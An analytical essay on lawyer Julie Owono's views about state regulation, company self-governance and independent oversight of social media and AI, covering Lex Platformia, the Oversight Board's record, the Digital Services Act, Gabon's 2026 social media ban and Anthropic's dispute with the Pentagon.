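# Julie Owono on state regulation, company self-governance and independent oversight of AI

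## Who Julie Owono is and what the dispute is about

Julie Owono is a French and Cameroonian lawyer who works on freedom of expression online. She is executive director of Internet Sans Frontières (Internet Without Borders), a French non-profit that campaigns against censorship and internet shutdowns. She is also a founding member of the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its decisions on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. For most of her career she has argued about social media, and in recent years she has also turned to artificial intelligence. She takes much the same position on both, that neither governments nor companies should make and enforce the rules alone.

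Many people would leave the job to either governments or companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, accepts that the big platforms may be biased but argues that government will only make matters worse. Lawmakers in the European Union, Texas and Florida have decided that government should step in. Owono distrusts both camps, for reasons that go back to her work before AI was much of a public issue.

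### From shutdowns to the Oversight Board

In January 2017 the government of Cameroon cut off the internet in the country's two English-speaking regions, where people had been demonstrating since the previous November against what they saw as their marginalisation. Owono described the shutdown within days in Internet Without Borders' *Regional Internet Blackout in Cameroon* (2017). The ministries offered no explanation, but her organisation obtained a recording of an apparent executive of MTN, a South African phone operator. He confirmed that the government had instructed the company in writing, under its operating licence, to interrupt service where the government feared for national security. In the Technology Policy Institute's podcast interview *Julie Owono on the Importance of Establishing a Democratic Agenda* (2022), Owono described the same pattern of private companies carrying out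 state orders on social media, where she said governments force companies to become "agents of censorship".

The connection came back after 94 days, as the digital rights group Access Now announced in *Victory in Cameroon*. The shutdown had affected five million residents, according to Internet Without Borders' *Access to information* (2017). Later that year the two organisations took the case to the UN Human Rights Committee.

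Internet Without Borders' *International Campaign to Bring Back Internet in Chad*, from January 2019, records that legal actions in national and international courts had failed to restore normal access to social media there. The group turned to demonstrations in Paris and N'Djamena, and raised money to buy Chadians virtual private networks, which let users get around a block. Someone who has watched those legal actions fail has some reason to doubt that law alone will restrain a government.

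She does not oppose regulation, though. In Adweknow's *Interview with Julie Owono, Executive Director of Internet Without Borders*, she complained that African governments impose no obligations on Google and Facebook. In a 2021 interview with the news site Rest of World, which the Berkman Klein Center (2021) at Harvard excerpted, she said her side had warned companies to invest more in moderation and to explain to the authorities that they too must follow a platform's rules.

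Meta named her to the Oversight Board in May 2020. In the Board's *Board Member Spotlight*, she said she had spent years documenting what happens when platforms fail users far from Silicon Valley, and did not want only to criticise from outside: "I wanted to be inside, doing the work." Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations.

In September 2021, Owono and Niousha Roshani, a specialist in technology and human rights, launched the Content Policy & Society Lab at Stanford University to bring civil society, companies and governments together on the rules for online content (Stanford PACS, 2021). Before that, Owono served on the expert group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO's Director-General appointed the group's 24 independent experts in March 2020, with a balance between regions, according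 to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). Public consultation on their first version drew more than 50,000 comments. Member states then negotiated the text, and UNESCO's General Conference adopted it in November 2021. Because the group's drafts reflect what a committee could agree on, they are only weak evidence of Owono's own views.

According to the Berkman Klein Center, where she is an affiliate, Owono has also earned a law degree from the Sorbonne, practiced at the Paris Bar, held a fellowship at Berkeley's Human Rights Center, advised the US State Department on democracy and content moderation, and served on the boards of the Committee to Protect Journalists and several other non-profits.

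### Who makes the rules

Owono distinguishes content moderation from content governance, which people often confuse. Content moderation is the enforcement of a platform's rules on what users post, whether by people or by software. Content governance is the whole process of making, applying and reviewing those rules, including moderation. The dispute is mostly about governance, and there are three common answers to who should write the rules, who should apply them, and who should be able to overrule a bad decision.

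State regulation means binding rules that governments, regulators and courts make and enforce. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets out the duties of online platforms, is a clear example.

Under self-governance, a company writes and enforces its own rules, and nobody votes on them. Facebook's community standards are an example. The American Enterprise Institute's *Social Media and the Appearance of Corruption* explains that because platforms in the United States are private companies, the First Amendment protects their moderation and does not restrict it, and that users accept the rules when they sign up.

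Multistakeholder governance brings governments, companies, civil society and outside experts into the decision. Owono's favourite example is again Cameroon, where the government blocked social media after the regional shutdown. In 2018 her organisation helped to convene a round table. By her account in the Technology Policy Institute interview, officials could not see why Facebook and Twitter left up posts that the officials considered wrong, and nobody had answered their complaint. Her side urged the companies to publish their rules and explain how to report a post. Local groups described the hate speech and false news that they saw staying online. Phone operators came because they carry out the blocks, and American and EU diplomats were also invited. The government decided against further blocking, and as of 2022 she knew of no incident since.

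The episode clearly convinced her, but this is her own account of a success that her organisation contributed to, and it cannot show whether the talks or something else kept the connection on. She also concedes that the method needs a government willing to listen, and that some are not. Her own lab was cautious about the model at first. *What The Multistakeholder Approach Can Bring to Content Policy Debates*, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's announcement of a 2021 seminar, acknowledged that the scale and speed of online content call for further experiment.

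The Oversight Board does not fit neatly under any of the three. Owono calls it independent oversight, meaning review of a company's conduct by a body that neither the company nor a government controls. The World Economic Forum's *Oversight Board* page lists it under "platform self-governance". The label matters because if the Board is only a refined form of self-governance, then her alternative to relying on companies is partly a company product.

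### Why rules for social media bear on AI

The two fields overlap partly because social media already runs on AI. Algorithms decide which posts a user sees first, and software removes many posts before any person looks at them. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), prepared by an expert group that included Owono, lists the moderation and curation of content on social media and search engines among the practices that affect freedom of expression. Meta has since announced that it will use AI more to enforce its rules and rely less on outside human moderators. A user who disputes the removal of a post may therefore be disputing a decision made by an AI system.

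Chatbots take this further than platforms, which at least show users a list of posts. Laure de la Raudière, who heads the French telecoms regulator Arcep, warned in April 2026 that AI now selects and ranks content in ways users cannot easily see, and that people increasingly rely on one ready-made answer. The Oversight Board's agenda has also moved toward AI, and the 2026 headlines on its news page include AI-generated videos and the governance of chatbots for teenagers.

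The other link is that AI developers now write their own codes of conduct, much as platforms did. Owono's main example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set conditions for training and releasing new models. Anthropic wrote the policy itself and changed it in February 2026. Owono sees this as a repeat of what happened with platforms' community standards. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, made a similar comparison in *Spotlight*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech, when he said the surge of worry about chatbots reminded him of the worry about social media five years earlier.

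The analogy is limited because community standards govern what other people say on a company's service, while a scaling policy governs what the company itself builds. A company can restore a wrongly deleted post after an appeal, but it may be impossible to recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. So experience with social media is a better guide to some AI problems, such as what a chatbot may say or whether a state may ban it, than to others.

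Owono gives her overall position in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026). She argues that companies enforce their own rules when it suits them, and that governments regulate when it is politically useful and often overreach. She wants a third layer of oversight, independent of both and "answerable only to the public interest". It would consist of many bodies rather than one: oversight boards, civil society watchdogs, academic labs and councils of users.

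### The three-part test

When Owono judges a law, a shutdown or a ban, she uses a standard from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty. The article protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and pass on information, and lets states limit that freedom if the limit passes a three-part test. The Cameroon shutdown shows how each part works.

First, the limit needs a clear basis in law. People must be able to find the rule and understand what it forbids, and the rule must not give officials unlimited discretion. Cameroon's government acted by instructing phone companies. A clause in an operator's licence may oblige the operator to obey, but ordinary users can't learn from it what the law forbids. Owono also objected in 2017 that the authorities had shown no judge's authorisation.

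Second, the limit must serve a legitimate aim and be necessary to achieve it. The Covenant lists the aims: the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. The MTN recording gave national security as the ground, so on its face the aim might pass. Owono seldom contests aims. In 2022 she said of Cameroon's stated wish to fight false news and hate speech, "noble aim, but terrible and counterproductive means". She usually disputes necessity, meaning whether the government could have reached the same end without silencing people.

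Third, the limit must be proportionate, meaning that its harm to expression must not outweigh its benefit. The shutdown fails this test most obviously. To stop some people from spreading rumours, the government disconnected everyone in two regions for three months, including patients looking for medical advice and students trying to study.

Writers divide the test in slightly different ways, but the substance is the same. Owono's 2026 article names legality, proportionality and necessity, and adds the legitimate aim a few lines later.

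The treaty binds states but not companies such as Meta or Anthropic. Owono explained in 2022 that governments have signed up to human rights law, while companies commit to it voluntarily, under growing pressure from society, and Meta has done so. A user whose post Meta deletes therefore cannot hold the company to Article 19 as she could a government, and must rely on Meta to keep its commitment or on someone who can make it do so.

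The test also needs adjustment before it can be applied to companies. *Trump in the Rearview Mirror*, from the Dangerous Speech Project, on whose board Owono sits, points out that human rights law is a guide to how to regulate, not a list of which posts a company should ban. It does not define hate speech. It also lets governments restrict speech for national security, a judgement that companies should not make on a government's behalf. The gap is wider with AI. The test can help to decide whether a country may block a chatbot, but it offers little guidance on how much safety testing a developer owes the public before releasing a model, because that question does not involve a limit on anyone's expression.

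### What the record consists of

Owono's views are scattered over interviews and short articles. The fullest statement is still the 2022 podcast interview. Two articles from the same year in the online journal Just Security cover a threat by Kenyan authorities to ban Facebook and what she calls Lex Platformia, the body of quasi-legal rules that platforms have developed among themselves. Just Security also published the 2026 article on AI, and its *Julie Owono* page lists her as a member of its Board of Editors. Most of the remaining material comes from a 2026 television debate and some appearances on behalf of the Oversight Board. Much of this material is spoken, so the wording is often imprecise. In the 2022 interview, for example, she referred to the good "90%" of the internet and immediately added that she had made up the number.

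Her seat on the Board gives her knowledge that most commentators lack. She said in that interview that, as an activist, she used to think removing bad content was easy for a company with Meta's money, and that working on the Board humbled her. Members also see confidential information from Meta. Carozza said on the podcast that the Board has to negotiate over what it can reveal, so outsiders cannot always check what members report.

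The seat also gives her an interest in the outcome. Meta picked her as one of the first members and is still the only contributor to the trust that pays for the Board. She discloses both facts in the 2026 article. She was less careful in the podcast, in an episode that the Board sponsored, when she said that on AI the Board was an independent entity with "no stake" beyond keeping people at the centre. That is hard to accept, because the Board has good reason to want new sponsors and a wider role. Carozza said in the same conversation that success over the next five years would mean more bodies like the Board, and lessons from it shaping the oversight of AI. A later episode of Ctrl-Alt-Speech, *Honey, I Shrunk the Kids' Internet*, listed a report by the newsletter Platformer that Meta had discussed ending the Board's funding.

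None of this makes her wrong, and she has publicly attacked Meta's retreat from moderation while sitting on the Board. But her praise of the Board deserves somewhat less weight, and her criticisms of it more, since criticizing it runs against her own interest.

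## State regulation: what she wants from law and how she fears it will be misused

Owono's case for law starts from the power platforms hold without it. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *How a Texas law could impact First Amendment rights and content moderation* (2022), she asked on the radio station WBUR whether a democracy should "leave two private companies the decision on what we can say". In a French debate that January, she had already objected that private companies rule over public speech without any check, even in democracies, according to a summary by the think tank Renaissance Numérique, *Comment reprendre la main sur l’espace public en ligne ?* (2022).

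In the Adweknow interview, she said that few African governments seemed to care about users' personal data. She pointed to Free Basics, a Facebook app that gave people free access to part of the web. Facebook and the phone operators chose which part, with no transparency.

Her clearest request is for data. She argued in the French debate that governments cannot regulate content sporadically, and that good rules need reliable figures, which only the platforms have. Her Stanford lab wanted public authorities and researchers to have real-time access to this data, under strict rules, so that they could answer questions such as whether the Cambridge Analytica scandal influenced the Brexit vote. She also wants judges involved, and objected to rules that make platforms remove posts within 24 hours without a judge, because she sees the courts as guaranteeing the balance between free expression and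 national security.

She has also suggested licensing, a much stronger measure. In the Technology Policy Institute interview, she said that anyone launching a new cybersecurity product has to seek authorisation and licensing, and "I think we should do the same with safety." She did not say who would grant the licence or on what conditions. This is a large omission for someone who fears state control of speech, since a government that licenses platforms can refuse a licence to one it dislikes.

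Owono and Mörch's primer on virtual worlds, *Content Governance in the Metaverse* (2022), has a heading on the importance of proactive state regulation but very little text under it. They thought the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) addressed immersive social media only in a limited way. They also asked whether the risk assessments it requires would only check compliance, or could also guide research on products that do not exist yet. They urged lawmakers to learn from past mistakes and design rules in advance, but proposed no particular rule. So Owono clearly wants law, but has said little about what should be in it. By March 2023, she was stressing the limits of law, saying in PolCommTech's *Meta Oversight Board with Julie Owono* (2023) that governments "cannot solve this alone by just regulating".

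### How a law turns a company into a censor

She has said far more about how such laws go wrong. She has never described the whole process in one place, but her examples are consistent with each other. A government announces an aim that few people oppose, such as fighting false news. It then writes a vague law that requires platforms to remove posts that break it and penalises them for leaving those posts up. Platforms often cannot tell whether a post is false, and keeping it is much riskier than deleting it, so they delete it. The government can thus silence a critic without going to court, and the critic sees only that Facebook removed the post.

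Her main example in 2022 was India, where she said the authorities had adopted a law against fake news a year earlier and then used it to make companies take down criticism of the government's handling of the pandemic. She named neither the law nor any removed post, so the example illustrates her fear but is limited evidence for it.

Turkey, by her account, went further and required foreign platforms to keep a representative in the country to receive removal requests. She worried about the person in that job, who would sometimes have to refuse a government that could arrest them. Article 13 of the DSA also requires platforms based outside the EU to appoint a legal representative inside it, so the requirement is not limited to repressive states. The danger in Turkey depends on what the state can do to the representative and whether a court would stop it.

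Her most recent examples are African. In August 2026 she told Africanews that Tanzanian authorities were linked to a request that led Meta to temporarily restrict the accounts of the activist Maria Sarungi Tsehai. Owono asked whether a company should take down a whole account because its owner disputes how an election was run.

In the same debate she said that a Cameroonian law of 2010 makes it an offence to publish information online that the author cannot prove true, and that an Ivorian law of 2013 criminalises some online criticism of the president. Such laws threaten speakers directly and don't depend on platforms to enforce them. If her description of the Cameroonian law is right, it also reverses the burden of proof, so someone who reports that an official took a bribe commits an offence unless they can prove it, even if the report is true.

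Owono also cited Junior Ngombe, a Cameroonian activist whom the authorities arrested after he urged people on a TikTok livestream to vote in the 2025 presidential election. Africanews did not report the charge, so his case shows that online political speech is risky in Cameroon, but not that the authorities used the 2010 law against him.

In 2022 she said that many of the governments behind such measures were simply "lost" rather than repressive, having gone within a few years from one television channel to a flood of information they could not control. She also sees a danger in laws that force platforms to keep posts up. On the PolCommTech podcast she was sceptical of American states that want to stop platforms from moderating by political affiliation, "whatever that means". Such laws put the government in charge of moderation, as laws that force removal do.

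### Gabon's ban under the three-part test

A government that cannot get a platform to remove enough content can block the platform. Gabon's media regulator, the High Authority for Communication, did this on 17 February 2026, blocking Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. It lifted the suspension on 24 October (Amoussou, 2026, *Gabon : les réseaux sociaux de retour après 8 mois de suspension*). In her 2026 Just Security article, Owono gives the ban as an example of officials drifting into censorship. She writes only that it is "not clear" that comprehensive bans pass the three-part test, and does not apply the test to Gabon's ban. Applying it makes the case against Gabon stronger than she puts it.

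When the regulator restored access, its president welcomed the legal tools the government had put in place to govern responsible use of social media, according to L'Union's *Gabon : la HAC lève la mesure de suspension des réseaux sociaux*. If those rules were new in October, nobody could have consulted them in February. The regulator may have based the suspension on some general power over the media, but such a power would not tell a user in Libreville which posts could lead to a suspension.

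Owono's article quotes three of the regulator's stated reasons for the suspension: the "spread of false information", "cyberbullying" and the "unauthorised disclosure of personal data". Bullying and leaks of personal data harm the rights of others, which the Covenant allows states to protect. False information is not on the Covenant's list, so the government would have to connect it to something that is, such as public order. According to allAfrica's *Gabon Lifts Social Media Ban* (2026), the regulator did argue that online content was fuelling conflict. Teachers and civil servants were on strike over pay and conditions at the time, and the opposition called the suspension an abuse of power. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that the regulator's reasons were a pretext.

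The ban's necessity is harder to defend. The government could have asked the platforms to remove particular posts, or prosecuted people who published others' private data. The regulator ended the ban once new rules and agreements were in place, which suggests a narrower remedy was available. A defender might answer that the government needed the ban as leverage to get those agreements. That would make the ban useful, but it would also mean the regulator had cut off the public to put pressure on someone else.

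The ban fails most clearly on proportionality. It silenced everyone who used the platforms lawfully, including businesses that depended on them, because some people had misused them. Many of those who had misused them got round the ban with virtual private networks, so the country suffered all of its harm but got only part of the intended effect.

When Gabon lifted the ban, it imposed strict identification rules, as Channel Africa reports in *Gabon lifts eight-month social media ban under strict identification rules*. L'Union's *Réseaux sociaux au Gabon* calls the suspension questionable and compares the new criminal penalties to a sword of Damocles over users' heads. Gabon has in effect moved from blocking platforms to threatening speakers, as Owono says Cameroon does. The new rules may satisfy the first part of the test, since people can read them. Whether they satisfy the other two parts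 depends on what they punish and whether government critics can still post without giving the state their names.

Owono's article puts Indonesia and Malaysia's bans on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in the same list, but they deserve separate treatment. The two governments acted after users made sexualised deepfakes of women and children with Grok, which is a graver and more specific harm than "false information". They also blocked only one chatbot and left people free to use others. Blocking only the image tools might have been enough, so it is unclear whether the full bans were necessary. Australia's age limit for social media is another distinct case. It has a clear basis in statute and a widely shared aim, but it excludes a whole age group, and Owono objects that it risks undermining minors' rights to expression and information.

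She admits she has no settled alternative to bans. Musk's critics accuse him of ignoring orders from Brazilian judges, and she concedes that an outright ban on such a company "may be tempting". Some countries fine companies that disobey and others have explored criminal liability, but she endorses neither. This is a weakness in her position, because a government that is not allowed to ban a platform needs another way to make it obey.

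### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Owono's leading example of overreach in AI is the US Department of Defense's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" in early 2026. She wrote that the decision had perplexed many people, and that some saw it as political retaliation and possibly a breach of constitutional rights. She attributed the charge to others, but used it as evidence that governments often overreach.

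The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The government argued that Anthropic was a security risk because it could influence its models after delivery. A military that depends on a model has reason to worry if the supplier can change how it behaves, but that worry would apply to most AI suppliers, and it does not explain why the government singled out the one that had asked for limits.

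In August 2026 a federal court in California backed the charge that Owono repeated, finding that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, the government's main measure, by two votes to one. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the government's security argument, and its ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic could at least put its case to judges who were free to rule against the government, which is the safeguard Owono asked for in France.

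### The Digital Services Act

The DSA is the hardest case for her, because it shares features with the laws she fears but comes from a democracy with working courts. Under its basic procedure, "notice and action", anyone can report a post as illegal. The platform must then decide whether to remove the post, and must give the affected user its reasons. The DSA does not define illegal content, and Owono and Mörch note that this is a matter for each member state. A user who disagrees with the platform's decision can complain to the platform and then go to an outside dispute body. Platforms must give priority to reports from organisations with "trusted flagger" status, but they still decide whether to remove the post.

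Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess every year the "systemic risks" that their services create (Article 34) and reduce them (Article 35). These risks include illegal content as well as negative effects on elections, civic discourse, public health and users' mental well-being. Independent auditors check the platforms' compliance every year, and researchers can apply for access to their data. The European Commission supervises these platforms together with national regulators, as France's Conseil d’État has described, and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined Musk's platform X €120 million for breaking transparency rules.

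Owono called the draft rules on data access a positive first step in January 2022. That June she placed the DSA close to laws that "try to strike the right balance", but added, without elaborating, that there were still lots of things to be said about it. She has said little about the DSA publicly since, and her 2026 article does not mention it. The omission is surprising because what she asks for is close to the outside audits and independent dispute bodies that the DSA makes compulsory in Europe.

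Her June 2022 summary of the DSA also touches on its weakest point. She explained that people could say what they wanted, but that platforms had to be careful with content that might harm democracy and society. Much of this content is legal, and Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte (2025), in *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance*, object to the DSA covering it. They apply the three-part test to Articles 34 and 35 and conclude that these fail on legality, because the DSA never defines a systemic risk and describes the individual risks too loosely for anyone to know what is allowed. They argue that a platform cannot comply without acting against some lawful posts, and that the heavy fines encourage it to remove too much.

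They also criticise Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner in charge, for warning Musk about harmful content before Musk broadcast a conversation with Donald Trump, who was running for president. Two years earlier, Owono had said, in praise of the DSA, that a meeting with Breton was probably one of the most humbling things to happen to Musk in this field. An official with enough authority to make a platform's owner take the law seriously can also use it to pressure him over an interview.

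*Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, defends the DSA. It argues that the law limits private power by giving users a right to challenge removals, and that excessive deletion is evidence of the platforms' power, not of state censorship. The second argument is weak against Owono, whose main point is that a state can get a company to do the censoring. The paper also concedes that a law encourages excessive deletion if it punishes missed illegal posts more severely than wrongful removals. Its better argument is that European courts weigh each restriction against other rights, which makes the comparison with China or Iran misleading.

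But other countries can copy the text of the DSA without having comparable courts. Del Campo and her co-authors, who work in Argentina, want governments elsewhere to know what to fix before they adopt similar laws. The DSA Human Rights Alliance's *Principles for a Human Rights-Centered Application of the Digital Services Act* (2026), from a global coalition of civil society groups, warns that copying the DSA without regard to the rule of law can damage online freedom. It advises regulators not to make police forces trusted flaggers, and to consider how independent a country's institutions are before helping it to write such a law. Owono's distinction between balanced laws and bad ones also needs to take account of those institutions. A duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" may be tolerable where a judge can overrule the regulator, but in Cameroon it could be used in much the same way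 as the law of 2010.

### What African regulators have won

Some African states have used law against the platforms without restricting anyone's speech. The digital policy organisation CIPESA (2026) compares three countries, two of which count against a general distrust of state regulation.

Nigeria's competition and data protection authorities began a joint investigation of Meta in 2020. After 38 months they concluded that it had taken Nigerians' data without consent, abused its dominant position and treated Nigerian consumers worse than those in other regions. The competition authority fined it $220 million in July 2024, and a tribunal rejected Meta's appeal in April 2025. Meta threatened to leave the country, but its services were still running when the payment deadline passed that June. Neither side has announced whether Meta paid. In October 2025 Meta settled out of court with the data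 protection authority over a separate $32.8 million fine.

South Africa got more without setting out to punish anyone. Its Competition Commission spent over two years examining how large platforms and AI companies affect local journalism. It found that platforms were keeping readers and advertising money that used to sustain news outlets, and that AI developers had trained models on South African news without paying for it. Google agreed to a support package of 688 million rand (about $41.6 million), and Meta, TikTok and Microsoft committed to new ways for publishers to earn money. The commitments are binding, and a levy of 5–10% on digital advertising revenue would follow if the companies failed to comply.

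These cases make Owono's old complaint that African governments impose no obligations on the platforms look out of date. They also suggest a distinction she has not drawn clearly, between regulating content and regulating how companies use data and market power. Both regulators did the second, so neither needed to decide which posts were true or harmful, and the mechanism she fears did not apply. The character of the government does not explain this, because Nigeria also blocked Twitter for several months in 2021, while it was investigating Meta.

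Uganda is much closer to her fears, because the state punished a company for refusing to carry its propaganda. In January 2021, days before a general election, Meta took down accounts involved in influence campaigns with ties to the government. Officials retaliated by making internet providers block Facebook, and in March 2026 the government confirmed that the ban would stay. Meta told officials that its revenue from Uganda was "negligible", so the ban gave it little reason to give in, but it hurt the estimated 7 to 10 million Ugandans who had relied on Facebook.

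CIPESA explains the different results mainly in economic terms. Nigeria and South Africa are large markets that the platforms do not want to lose, unlike most African countries. CIPESA therefore recommends that regulators work together, and points to an investigation of Meta by the competition authority of COMESA, a bloc of 21 eastern and southern African states. The investigation is at an early stage. Uganda belongs to the bloc, but Gabon and Cameroon do not.

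## Company rules and the Oversight Board: what she credits and where she finds them insufficient

Most African states lack the market power that let Nigeria and South Africa challenge the platforms. The rules that companies write for themselves strongly affect what citizens of these states can post. Owono takes those rules seriously and thinks they are turning into a kind of law.

### Lex Platformia

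She set out the idea of a Lex Platformia in *Twitter, Elon, Ye, and the “Lex Platformia”*, published by Just Security in late 2022, just after Elon Musk bought Twitter. The term is her name for the emerging rules on public expression that limit what users may say, explain how moderation works and set the penalties. She hoped these rules would end a "democratic anomaly" in which platforms made and applied their own rules in great secrecy.

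Her evidence was that platforms were converging. Services as different as Reddit, Facebook and Cloudflare all had written rules, and some had begun to separate the people who write the rules from those who apply them and those who oversee both. She also thought companies were borrowing from the Oversight Board, whose decisions she called "case law" for the new order. Three months after the Board's opinion on private addresses, Google let people ask it to remove their contact details from search results. Spotify announced a Safety Advisory Council, and Musk promised a moderation council for Twitter.

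This is weak evidence of copying. Google's timing may be a coincidence, Spotify's council only gives advice, and Musk never set his up. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's five-year report from December 2025, acknowledges that no other platform has taken similar steps.

In her 2026 Just Security article, Owono compares Lex Platformia to lex mercatoria, the commercial law that medieval merchants made among themselves. She says she drew on the concept in 2022, though that year's article does not mention it. The comparison works up to a point, since both sets of rules grew up across borders without a legislature. But a merchant who sued this year might be the defendant next year, so merchants had some reason to keep the rules fair. Facebook lacks that reason because its users never moderate the platform. This may be why Owono says such a system must have effective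 accountability from outside.

She expects Lex Platformia to bring predictability. She complained to the Technology Policy Institute in 2022 that platforms were making rules "scandal by scandal", and she wrote later that year that Lex Platformia would protect users "no matter the CEO, or the technology". But a company can usually rewrite its own rules whenever it likes, as both Meta and Anthropic have since done.

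### Governments as users and as censors

Owono wants platform rules to bind governments too. In a 2021 interview excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center, she said that officials who break the rules should lose access to the platform. The Board took a step in this direction in 2023, when it ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed the video but declined the Board's recommendation to suspend his accounts. Enforcing the rules against a government can also harm users, as Uganda's ban on Facebook shows.

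She also told Africanews in August 2026 that companies should test every government request for legality, necessity and proportionality. She took these principles from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, investors, academics and rights groups. Under this test, Meta would have had to ask which law the Tanzanian activist Maria Sarungi Tsehai had broken, and whether removing a particular post would be enough. Restricting her whole accounts also stopped her from posting anything else, so it is hard to see how that could be proportionate. Africanews did not report Meta's reasons.

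A company that applies this test in private has a commercial reason to give in to government requests. The Board has made these requests more visible. After the Board ruled on a post about the solitary confinement of the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan, Meta agreed to tell users when a government request led to a removal and, where the law allows, who made it. Meta reports that it now notifies nearly all users whose content it restricts under local law (Turner 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). This partly addresses Owono's fear of censorship that users cannot trace to a government.

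### How the Oversight Board works

Owono told Digital Africa that Facebook consulted her about the idea for the Oversight Board from 2018. The Board began taking cases in October 2020. Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board now has 21 members and recruits new ones itself. Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to add more. Its latest contribution, of $30 million, funds the Board through 2027, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

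A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals process can appeal to the Board, and Meta can also refer cases. A committee of members picks cases that raise problems beyond a single post. The Board then normally has 90 days to decide whether Meta followed its policies, values and human rights commitments. It applies the three-part test to Meta's rules, asking, for example, whether the user could have known that the post broke them.

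Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post unless doing so could violate the law, according to the Board's website. This exception matters to Owono's argument because the Board may be unable to make Meta restore criticism that a government has made illegal, and those are the cases that worry her most. The Board's other requests are recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may refuse.

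Owono said in 2022 that the Board had received 1.5 million appeals by October 2021 and had published 23 decisions. She added that some appeals amounted to "I don't like your CEO". In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Of the decisions, 31 were summary decisions, short rulings on posts where Meta has already admitted its mistake. By comparison, Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified under the DSA, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Platforms must engage with it in good faith, but its decisions do not bind them.

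Owono answers complaints about the small number of cases the Board decides by saying that one decision can change a rule for everybody. The Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", once caused more removals under Meta's rules than any other single word. Meta treated any use of it to describe a person on its list of dangerous individuals as praise. After Meta relaxed the rule on the Board's advice, the Board found that the daily number of posts containing the word rose by 19.5% among posts with over 50,000 views.

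But such changes depend on recommendations, and the Board's record on these is weaker than its headline figure suggests. In its five-year report, the Board credits Meta with implementing 75% of more than 300 recommendations. According to the annual report's breakdown, published information shows that Meta fully implemented only 60 of 317 and partially implemented another 47, about a third in total. For most of the rest of the 75%, Meta reports progress or says it has done the work but has not published proof.

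The appeals also come mostly from rich regions. In 2024 the United States and Canada accounted for 33% of them, and Sub-Saharan Africa for 3%. Owono suggested in 2022 that people who get nothing from reporting a crime to the police see little point in reporting a post to Facebook. The Board can correct for this imbalance when it selects cases, but only if people in underrepresented regions submit appeals. She told PolCommTech in 2023 that half of the selected cases came from what she calls the "global majority".

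### The question Facebook would not answer

On 7 January 2021, the day after a mob stormed the US Capitol, Facebook suspended Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely. It then asked the Oversight Board whether it had been right. The Board found that Facebook was justified in suspending him but not in doing so indefinitely, because its rules included no indefinite suspensions and no criteria for lifting them. The Board gave Facebook six months to decide on a proper penalty and accused the company of trying to avoid its responsibilities.

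Before ruling, the Board sent Facebook 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part, according to the decision, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Oversight Board Punts Ultimate Trump Decision Back to Facebook*. The Board wanted to know how the news feed affected the visibility of Trump's posts, and whether Facebook had studied its own design decisions in relation to the attack. Facebook's grounds for refusing included privacy, relevance and attorney-client privilege, according to Good Authority's *Yes, Facebook’s Oversight Board upheld Trump’s suspension. But here’s the bigger issue*.

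Owono insisted in the 2022 interview that this "was not a failure". She considered it a victory that the exchange happened in public, where other organisations could take up the question. She has a point, since a refusal on the record is better than silence, and companies had often not followed up on the countless recommendations she sent them as an activist.

But a court could have ordered Facebook to answer. The Knight First Amendment Institute had urged the Board to delay its ruling until Facebook commissioned an independent study of those design decisions, according to its *Knight Institute Responds to Oversight Board’s Decision*. Delay was probably the Board's best leverage, since Facebook wanted a ruling, but it would have prolonged the open-ended suspension that the Board considered unfair. The Board ruled without waiting for a study and recommended that Facebook review its own role.

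### The Taiwan anti-scam post

Owono's 2026 article cites a case from Taiwan as evidence that binding rulings make Meta correct itself. She writes that Meta took down an anti-scam video posted by Taiwanese authorities, then reversed its decision when the Board overturned it. She has the details wrong, and the mistake affects her argument.

According to the Oversight Board's *Taiwan Job Scam Warning*, a police department had shared an image, not a video, of cartoon pigs and a bird in police uniform, with a list of the warning signs of job scams. Meta's software removed it in July 2025 as suspected human exploitation, and a human reviewer upheld the removal. When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists saw the mistake and restored the post by October, three months before the Board ruled. Meta's *Taiwan Job Scam Warning* (2025) therefore records that the ruling required no further action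 on the post.

The mistake was corrected because the Board took notice of it, before the Board had used its binding power. Such attention is still valuable, but it reaches only the few posts that the Board selects. The Board also recommended that Meta warn users who engage with posts that its software flags as possible job scams but with too little certainty to remove them. Meta pointed to existing measures, such as warnings when people search for certain keywords, and said there would be no further updates. It labelled the recommendation "implementing in part" but, a few lines later, said it considered the recommendation implemented.

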